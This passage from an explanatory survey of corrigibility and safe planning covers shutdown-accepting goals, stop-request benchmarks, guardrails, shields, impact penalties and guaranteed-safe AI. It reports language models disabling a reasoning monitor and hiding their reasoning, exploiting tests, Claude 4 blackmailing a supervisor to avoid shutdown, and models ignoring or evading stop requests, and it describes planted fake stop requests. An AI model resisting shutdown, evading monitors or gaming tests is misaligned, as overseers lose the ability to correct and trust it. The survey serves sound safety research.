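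Under Thornley's proposal, an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random among the possible lengths and to do as well as possible within each, and the agents came close to doing both. In Thorstad's counterexample, a robot can deliver one parcel in a short run, or 100 if it extends the run. The trained agent extends the run only half the time and delivers 50.5 parcels on average, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it did its best within each length. Hudson also objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, so it may still resist.

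### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's own method changes the goal in three steps:

1. The agent gains a free option to refuse any update that arrives through an official channel.
2. Its new score for an action is the long-term value the action would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it really refuses them.
3. It gets a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.

If $Q(s, a_0)$ is the old long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while refusing updates, and $i$ is 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, the new score is

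$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

The agent maximises this score one step at a time. With $\delta = 0.01$, the robot's choices become:

| Plan | Old goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B, refuse updates | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B, accept updates | 0.7 | 1.01 |
| Switch off the radio, refuse updates | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch off the radio, accept updates | 0.9 | 0.91 |

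The planner chooses the second plan, which is what the operator wants. Switching off the radio lowers the score by 0.1 and gains nothing, because the score is already calculated as if no update will take effect.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal under which it doesn't matter which goal the agent has. Until the first update arrives, the agent does as well as it would have done under the old goal, and no other corrigible goal does better. The comparison assumes that what happens depends on the agent's actions and not on which goal is stored inside it. Preventing an update must also reduce a plan's value. If switching off the radio didn't, the last plan would tie with the second. Estimation errors could also lead the agent to choose the radio-off plan, if its learned value were more than 0.1 too high.

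A robot that accepts a stop command can still cause harm by stopping. It plans as if it will finish, so it might put a parcel on the stairs, planning to move it a minute later, and leave it there when the operator tells it to stop. Hudson relies on the original goal to account for this harm. To make any agents the robot builds corrigible too, the designer needs a list of the actions that would create non-corrigible agents, and Hudson offers only a rough approximation of that list.

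#### A test with code and a monitor

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a second model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat.

When the prompt mentioned that the models could disable this monitor, they did so in 73.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% with the transformed goal. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models became easier to stop, but they still tried to cheat about as often. None of the three set-ups included a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, so the experiment can't show whether the details of the transformation mattered. The models may have responded only to being told that they should accept shutdown.

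### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the other goal. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that a goal such as curing cancer always gives an AI reasons to avoid correction, so adding corrigibility as a second requirement is fragile. His proposal, *corrigibility as a singular target*, is to train an AI whose only aim is to keep its operators in control. It would carry out tasks carefully because its operators asked, and report problems it noticed.

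In the interruption calculation, a trip to B would then be worth 1 only while the operator still wanted it. Once the operator withdrew the request, completing the trip would be worth 0, so the planner would gain nothing by switching off the radio.

Harms himself calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing AI development would be wiser. Such an AI would have no values of its own that could lead it to refuse a harmful order, so safety would depend entirely on who operated it. Training might also produce a trait that only resembles corrigibility, such as a desire for the operators' approval. At the time of the interview, nobody had published a benchmark or training run that tested the idea.

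### Telling language models to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured what current models do when a stop request arrives during a task. They inserted one of six requests at various points in recorded runs of software tasks and collected the model's next response. The requests ranged from "stop now" to a notice that the token budget was nearly used up. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The main experiment had 63,000 trials across seven models.

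The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also tried the requests without any signature check, and separately planted fake requests in files the models read:

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
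|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about prompt injection. Fable 5 ignored nearly every fake request and many unsigned ones, but it always stopped on this benchmark when it could check the signature. Suspicion was also the most common reason models gave for carrying on in the Terminal-Bench trials that offered a check, though they used the check in few of those responses.

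Suspicion doesn't explain every case, since 60.8% of the failures in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Other failures look like confusion. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. A model's stated reason may also differ from the real cause of the failure.

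Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models obey a request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. There is less evidence about whether agents try to prevent such requests. Besides Hudson's monitor test, Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about its planned shutdown and blackmailed the supervisor responsible. In another experiment he discusses, some models avoided a shutdown script to finish their work, and clearer instructions greatly reduced this. He cautions that none of this shows how models would act if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

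A model that refuses to stop can keep acting only if the surrounding software carries out its next command. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes the refusal from the action, and treats a stop instruction as one more consideration for the model to weigh. Operators therefore need a stop control in the software that runs the model, and the model must not have permission to change it.

### Giving language models a new goal midway

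An operator who changes the goal needs the agent to keep working toward the new one, and a stop control can't ensure that. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt mid-run without announcing it, two models kept pursuing profit. The researchers counted a switch only if the agent's average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten steps. Intermediate results were very rare, so the exact threshold probably matters little.

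In a second test, the system prompt instructed the agents in advance to cut emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently identified when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then pursued profit poorly. When models instead took over from GPT-4o-mini in a 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

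Asking an agent what its goal is can miss this kind of failure. Arike and colleagues looked at the goals their agents stated at the end of runs in which the goal was switched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal in 240 runs, although agents in these experiments could buy the right stocks and still hold the wrong ones. In runs without outside pressure, the agents that stated a wrong goal nearly always described a mixture of the old and new goals.

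Where a task allows it, an operator can avoid much of this by ending the run and starting another with the new goal and no record of the old goal. The new agent still inherits the results of the old agent's work, such as a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, so the new goal should include instructions for handling them.

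## Limits on plans that hold for every goal

An operator with a working stop button may still press it too late to prevent damage, such as a broken vase. Designers can act earlier by adding a *guardrail*, a cost term or constraint that applies to every plan, whatever goal the operator enters. They have to identify the harm the guardrail should prevent, but they don't have to anticipate the goals. The guardrail also has to hold even when it interferes with the goal.

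### Penalties and hard constraints

The delivery robot's direct route to B takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the way round takes 6. A designer can add a penalty for a broken vase to each plan's cost, or impose a *hard constraint* that rejects every plan that breaks it. The result depends on the length of the detour:

| Way round | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
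| 6 steps | Breaks the vase (5 against 6) | Goes round (7 against 6) | Goes round |
| 10 steps | Breaks the vase (5 against 10) | Breaks the vase (7 against 10) | Goes round |
| Blocked | Breaks the vase | Breaks the vase | Finds no plan |

If $c(\pi)$ is the number of steps in plan $\pi$ and $h(\pi)$ is the number of vases it breaks, a planner with a penalty of $\lambda$ minimises

$$c(\pi) + \lambda\, h(\pi)$$

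With a hard constraint, the planner minimises $c(\pi)$ among the plans for which $h(\pi) = 0$. The penalty protects the vase only if $\lambda$ exceeds the number of steps the detour adds, which depends on the goal and the building. On a map with ten squares, no shortest route has more than 9 steps, so a penalty of 10 outweighs any detour. An open-ended goal such as "deliver as many parcels as possible" has no such limit, because breaking one vase might allow hundreds of extra deliveries.

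Under the hard constraint, the planner returns no plan if the way round is blocked, even when the parcel contains urgent medicine and most people would rather lose the vase. A ban on all risk could also keep the robot at its bay for ever, because a realistic world model gives every route some small chance of an accident. Designers can allow a small probability of harm instead, such as 1 in 10,000 per trip, but choosing that number means weighing safety against usefulness, just as choosing $\lambda$ does.

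### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's architecture adds the task cost to a guardrail cost for every predicted state. In slides from a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) calls the guardrails "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". But a large enough gain on the task can still outweigh an immutable term when the planner adds it to the task cost. In the vase example, the penalty was fixed at 3, and the robot still broke the vase once the detour took 10 steps.

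LeCun also describes guardrails as if they were constraints. Crest Africa quotes his proposal to hardwire AI systems so that they can only work towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". Giving every forbidden state an infinite cost would make guardrails act as constraints, but this would be awkward for gradient-based planners because an infinite cost has no slope to follow. LeCun's 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, recommend models that suit such planners.

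LeCun (2024) says that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that language models depend on fine-tuning for this. His design has an advantage here because a guardrail in the score applies to every plan the search considers, including plans for goals that never came up in training. A language model learns caution through training, and that caution may not carry over to a new situation.

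Steven Byrnes is the main critic of this claim. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard, open technical problem of what to put in the Intrinsic Cost module. This module is the fixed part of the cost, and Byrnes compares it to innate human drives such as the aversion to pain.

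LeCun's example of a simple guardrail, "don't run people over", is hard to implement because the guardrail receives the world model's predicted features, which are lists of numbers with no label for "person". A programmer would have to train a classifier to find people in those features, so the fixed rule would depend on a learned judgement that can be wrong. If the classifier fails to recognise a person bending down behind a trolley, the guardrail adds no penalty to a plan that hits that person. A strong search also tends to find plans that exploit such errors.

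The fixed cost also covers only the states that the planner predicts. For later states, LeCun's architecture relies on a learned critic. Whether the robot avoids harm an hour from now therefore depends on the critic, which, unlike the fixed cost, people can't read.

LeCun has compared AI safety to the reliability of turbojets, which engineers achieved through continuous refinement. The comparison is reasonable for failures that show up in tests and do limited damage, but less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure nobody could undo. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might solve the problem he identified.

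### Searching with a constraint automaton

Some rules concern the order of events, so a list of forbidden squares can't express them. Suppose the robot must ring a bell before entering the gap, so that someone can move the vase. A *constraint automaton* is a small state machine that tracks whether the robot has kept the rule. The automaton for this rule has three states. It starts in "not yet rung", moves to "rung" when the robot rings the bell, and moves to "violated" if the robot enters the gap without ringing.

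The planner then searches over pairs of a square and an automaton state. Ten squares and three states give 30 pairs, and the planner discards the ten that contain "violated". Every plan it finds follows the rule, and if it runs out of pairs without finding a plan, no plan can reach the goal without breaking the rule. Both conclusions hold only if the world model is right. The engineer can replace the automaton without changing the model or the goal.

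Long, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*, use this method to control a humanoid robot's arm. Their program divides the arm's possible joint positions into a grid and works out what space the arm would occupy at each point. This takes 50 minutes, but the program does it only once. For each new task, it then proceeds as follows:

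1. It labels a grid cell "unsafe" if the arm would touch an obstacle there, and "goal" only if the whole cell lies within the target region.
2. If the robot's own software has proposed a movement, it checks every cell along the way and rejects the movement if any cell is unsafe.
3. If it has no acceptable movement, it uses a search such as A* to find a path that satisfies $\Box\,\neg\,\text{unsafe} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{goal}$.

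The labelling takes about 10 milliseconds and the search about 100. Long and colleagues prove that arm positions in the same cell stay together under the same commands, so a plan that is safe on the grid is safe for the arm. The proof assumes that the arm responds linearly to commands. To allow for motor errors, they enlarge every obstacle by 1 cm, the largest error they measured. The certificate also holds only if the cameras locate the obstacles correctly and no obstacle moves after the search.

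The robot grasped an object on a table, pressed a lift button and picked a berry from among branches without a collision. It attempted each task only once, so the experiment shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how often it fails.

### Shields and learned safety filters

A *shield* is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions, whichever planner proposes them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for learning agents in 2018. The shield needs a model of what could happen after each action and a rule about what must never happen. Before the run, a program works out the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule for ever. It starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that don't break the rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

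$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i \,\}$$

Suppose a moving walkway carries the robot through squares $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and then into the vase, and the robot can't get off. The first round removes $w_3$, the second removes $w_2$ and the third removes $w_1$. The shield therefore stops the robot from stepping onto the walkway. A planner that checks only one move ahead would detect the danger only once the robot was at $w_3$, when it could no longer avoid the vase.

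The robot never breaks the rule if it starts in the final set, the shield has the true state, and the world changes only in ways the model allows. This holds for any goal, so the same shield works for every errand. But a shield doesn't guarantee progress. If a door has locked behind the robot and the only way forward would break the vase, the shield lets it wait forever.

Robots that use camera images have far too many states for this calculation, so researchers train a network to approximate it. A *learned safety filter* estimates how close the robot will come to a failure if it does its best to stay away. If $\ell(s,c)$ measures how far state $s$ is from violating constraint $c$, and $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state, the network should satisfy

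$$V(s,c) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(s,c),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a),c\big) \Big\}$$

The filter lets an action through if $V$ stays above a threshold afterwards. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one that has the highest $V$. Because $c$ is an input, like the planner's goal, the operator can set the constraint at run time. In AnySafe, which Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2025, the operator supplies an image of what to avoid, such as a photo of a broken vase.

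This flexibility weakens the guarantee. AnySafe uses labelled examples to calibrate how similar to the image a scene may become, which controls the error rate on examples like those. This calibration doesn't prove that the world model predicts correctly or that the network has learned the right $V$.

### An untrusted planner on a simulated Moon

Another option is to let a planner make mistakes where they do little damage and check it strictly where they would be permanent. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated rover that repairs equipment near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only working replacement module is inside another unit that is switched on. Removing the module permanently ruins a connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon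 drop below the horizon.

A language model proposes the actions, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry them out. The program records each fact as true, false or undecided, using sensor readings and a small set of trusted starting facts. Neither the language model's statements nor the inventory records can change these entries. The program runs a reversible action unless a precondition is recorded as false, but runs an irreversible one only if every precondition is recorded as true. Permission from Earth is one of the preconditions for removing the module. If facts are missing, the program finds the set of measurements that would settle them in time with the fewest resources.

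Huang and colleagues prove three guarantees:

1. **Safety:** No irreversible action starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the records are.
2. **Cost:** No equally safe method that relies on the same knowledge could settle the missing facts more cheaply, except where an ordinary action would reveal them.
3. **Termination:** Every run ends with the goal verified or with a *certified hold*, a stop with a proof that no such method could carry out the blocked action during the rest of the mission.

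The safety guarantee requires that conclusive sensor readings are true and that actions change only the facts listed for them. The termination guarantee also requires a planner that always finds a valid plan when one exists, and nobody can prove that a language model will do this.

In 21,000 simplified trials with accurate sensors, the rover took no hazardous action. Some of these trials used only false records, and in others the researchers sabotaged every plan that contained an irreversible action. A rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. Huang and colleagues then ran missions in a detailed physics simulation with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner:

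| Rule | Runs | Irreversible actions proposed too early | Carried out | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before irreversible actions | 58 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Act unless a precondition is known to be false | 36 | 21 | 21 | 8 |

Of the 23 early proposals in the first row, the researchers had inserted four and the language model made the other 19 in normal operation, so the check prevented mistakes that really happen. Runs with the check were also fairly fast. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the program verified everything before every action.

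Real sensors make errors, and 0.72% of the readings in the physics simulation were wrong. In the simplified trials, no hazardous actions occurred at error rates up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. These trials treated errors as independent, so a shadow that corrupted several readings at once could do more harm.

The safety guarantee covers only actions that someone has classified as irreversible. Huang and colleagues treat picking up and putting down objects as reversible, which is true when nothing goes wrong. But under the safe rule, the rover dropped objects 10 times in 196 attempts, and it had no way to pick anything up off the ground. Five runs ended because of such a drop. The delivery robot would have a similar problem if its model recorded a move through the gap only as a change of position. The program would count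 the move as reversible, and the robot would break the vase even though the theorem still held.

### Language models and unstated dangers

Language models have some common sense about harm, so they might avoid dangers that nobody has written down. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. In one example, the instruction is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Screening the goal wouldn't help because the request is harmless, but a plan would endanger the child if it left the knife on the table instead of putting it in a drawer.

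Each task comes in two PDDL versions. The language model receives the ordinary one, which includes facts such as "a child is near the table". The hidden version also contains a danger counter, which goes up when the robot takes a certain action under certain conditions, such as placing a knife on a table with a child nearby. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and leaves the counter at zero. A program checks this, rather than another language model.

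Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. These are four of the five models that reached the goal in over 90% of them:

| Model | Plans that reached the goal | Share of those plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | About 71% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 99.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 48% |

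A model that almost always finds a plan can therefore choose a dangerous one in a fifth to a half of cases. To measure caution separately from planning skill, the researchers also checked whether each plan would have avoided the danger if all its actions had been possible. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that reached the goal ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that would have avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The overall safety rate was close to the product of these two shares. Larger open models were safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

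Zhang and colleagues ran these tests in late 2025, and newer models may avoid danger more often. Three proprietary reasoning models already avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, which suggests that some training methods help. Real tasks may also be harder than the benchmark. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to the descriptions, GPT-5 mini still found valid plans almost every time, but the share of tasks in which it avoided danger fell by 24 percentage points.

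For each task, standard planning software had produced both a safe plan and an unsafe one. So a symbolic planner can avoid a danger once someone has written it down. Language models might also do much better when they can read the rule. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeGen-LLM* using PDDL3, a version of the planning language with a field for constraints on the whole plan. They first trained models on correct plans, then rewarded them based on results from the plan checker VAL. Breaking a safety rule earned a lower reward than any other kind of failure except unreadable output.

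Their best model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 88% to 100% of the problems in four domains and broke a safety rule in at most 2%. Each domain had only 50 test problems, and even zero violations in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The test problems also came from the domains used in training, so they don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of rule. When the researchers gave the model the problems in ordinary language, violations rose from an average of 0.5% to 4%.

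Adding a program that sent faulty plans back for correction raised average success from 95.5% to 97.5%. For a hard constraint, the program should also refuse to run any plan that still fails. Using a language model can save time on large problems. In a separate test on 48 hard problems in each of two domains, GPT-5.2 solved them all, while two symbolic planners with a five-minute limit solved between 15% and 65%.

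### Incomplete goals and side effects

Most harms of this kind happen because neither the goal nor the constraints mention them. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out that side effects (changes the goal doesn't mention) may be good or bad, and that a faulty model may fail to predict them.

When one engineer writes both the model and the goal, the two tend to match, because someone who has to list the effects of entering the gap will probably think of the vase. Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models weaken this connection. The operator may not know that the model has a fact for the vase, or may misunderstand a learned label such as "small". The model may not represent the vase at all. If the system accepts ordinary language, the operator may also assume that it will fill in obvious requirements, as a person would.

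A learned model that is general enough to represent vases, carpets and people can also help the planner detect side effects that the operator never considered. This works only if training preserves details irrelevant to the original task, so Klassen and colleagues recommend that models learn more of an action's effects than one objective requires.

The simplest method is to minimise the number of facts a plan changes, but this counts a moved chair the same as a broken vase. Earlier work by Klassen and colleagues tried to identify harmful changes by their effect on other agents. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. When the planner minimises the number of goals the animals can no longer reach, its plan includes cleaning a few squares on the way. Someone had to list the animals' possible goals by hand, and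 Klassen and colleagues say that such methods still need faster algorithms.

Even good language models can overlook dangers to people and their surroundings. In DESPITE, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan for 74% of the tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment, and for 65% of the tasks that endangered people.

### How impact penalties work and fail

An *impact penalty* discourages large changes without listing them. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring impact by the states that an agent can no longer reach. In a simplified version, let $R(s,x)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$, and 0 otherwise. If $S$ is the set of all states and $b$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, the penalty is

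$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big\{0,\; R(b,x) - R(s,x)\big\}$$

The delivery robot's ten squares, with the vase whole or broken, make 20 states. At the start the robot can reach 19 of them, because it can't be in the gap with the vase whole. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only 10, so the penalty is (19 − 10)/20, or 0.45. With a weight of 10, the direct route's total is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. The way round has a lower total, 6, so the robot goes round. Nobody had to specify that vases matter, but the model had to include the vase.

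The penalty would be just as large for crushing a worthless paper cup. The designer also has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. If the weight is too low, the robot still causes the damage, and if it is too high, the robot won't do useful work that can't be undone, such as cooking a meal.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. If $b$ is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from making permanent changes. A visitor who eats a sandwich makes every state with a whole sandwich unreachable, so the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the sandwich away. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but it can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the penalty counts every difference from that alternative, and the operator tells the robot to catch a falling vase. The vase would have broken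 without the robot, so once the robot has caught it and collected the reward, it can reduce its penalty by dropping the vase.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed comparing each action with waiting at that moment, and measuring how the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

$$\sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait}) \,\big|$$

Here $Q_i$ is the value of an action for the $i$-th of these other goals. Because the formula counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages the robot from collecting master keys it doesn't need. A goal-agnostic planner suits this method because it can estimate each $Q_i$ by planning for the other goals. But if the robot has already pushed a trolley towards the vase, the vase will break whether the robot waits or drives away, so neither action adds to the penalty. The planner therefore has to look far enough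 ahead to count the damage when it considers the push.

### Review before execution in the open agency model

People can also look for harm in a plan themselves. In his *open agency model* of 2023, the researcher Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among separate AI systems instead of building one agent that does everything:

1. Several models propose different plans.
2. Other models predict the consequences, criticise the plans and compare them.
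3. People choose a plan, change one or reject them all.
4. Separate systems carry out limited parts of the chosen plan while others monitor the results.

The reviewers would see both of the delivery robot's routes before it moved. Someone who passes the vase every day could reject the direct route even if the model didn't include the vase. Klassen and colleagues make a similar point about an older method that generates varied plans for the user to choose from, though they warn that this may take more effort than people can spare.

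Reviewers also have to notice the problem. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous plan in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, all three may miss nearly one in ten. Drexler therefore recommends using models that differ from each other. The plans must be specific enough to judge. A robot that replans after every movement can't wait for reviewers each time, so people would have to approve limits on its movements instead and have a shield or similar program enforce them.

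### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more general framework called *guaranteed-safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification. The AI that produces the plans can be as opaque as a language model, because the proof concerns what it does in the world model.

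Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this idea since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The closest working examples remain narrow. Long and colleagues' robot arm has a model, a specification and a proof, but the specification covers only collisions and similar spatial rules. Huang and colleagues' rover relies on about 360 facts that engineers chose in advance. Nobody has yet extended such a guarantee to a general-purpose AI acting in the open world.

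The main objection is that the model and the specification carry most of the burden. Harm can occur because the AI violates the specification even though the model is right, because the model is wrong, or because the specification doesn't mention the harm. The total probability is therefore at most

$$p_{\text{proof}} + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{spec}}$$

Suppose the verifier proves that $p_{\text{proof}}$ is below one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance of a serious error in the model and a 2% chance of an important omission from the specification. The bound is then about 3%, and proving that $p_{\text{proof}}$ is a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and data than anyone can obtain.

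Supporters can reply that people can inspect the model and the specification, test them separately and reuse them for every goal. A specification of harm also doesn't have to describe everything people want. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the actual outcome is one it allows for. Long and colleagues applied this idea on a small scale when they added 1 cm to every obstacle.

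But fewer plans pass when the model allows for more outcomes. If engineers are so unsure of the delivery robot's steering that they add half a metre to every wall in the model, the thicker walls may block the way round as well as the gap. The vase is then safe, but the verifier rejects every plan for reaching B.
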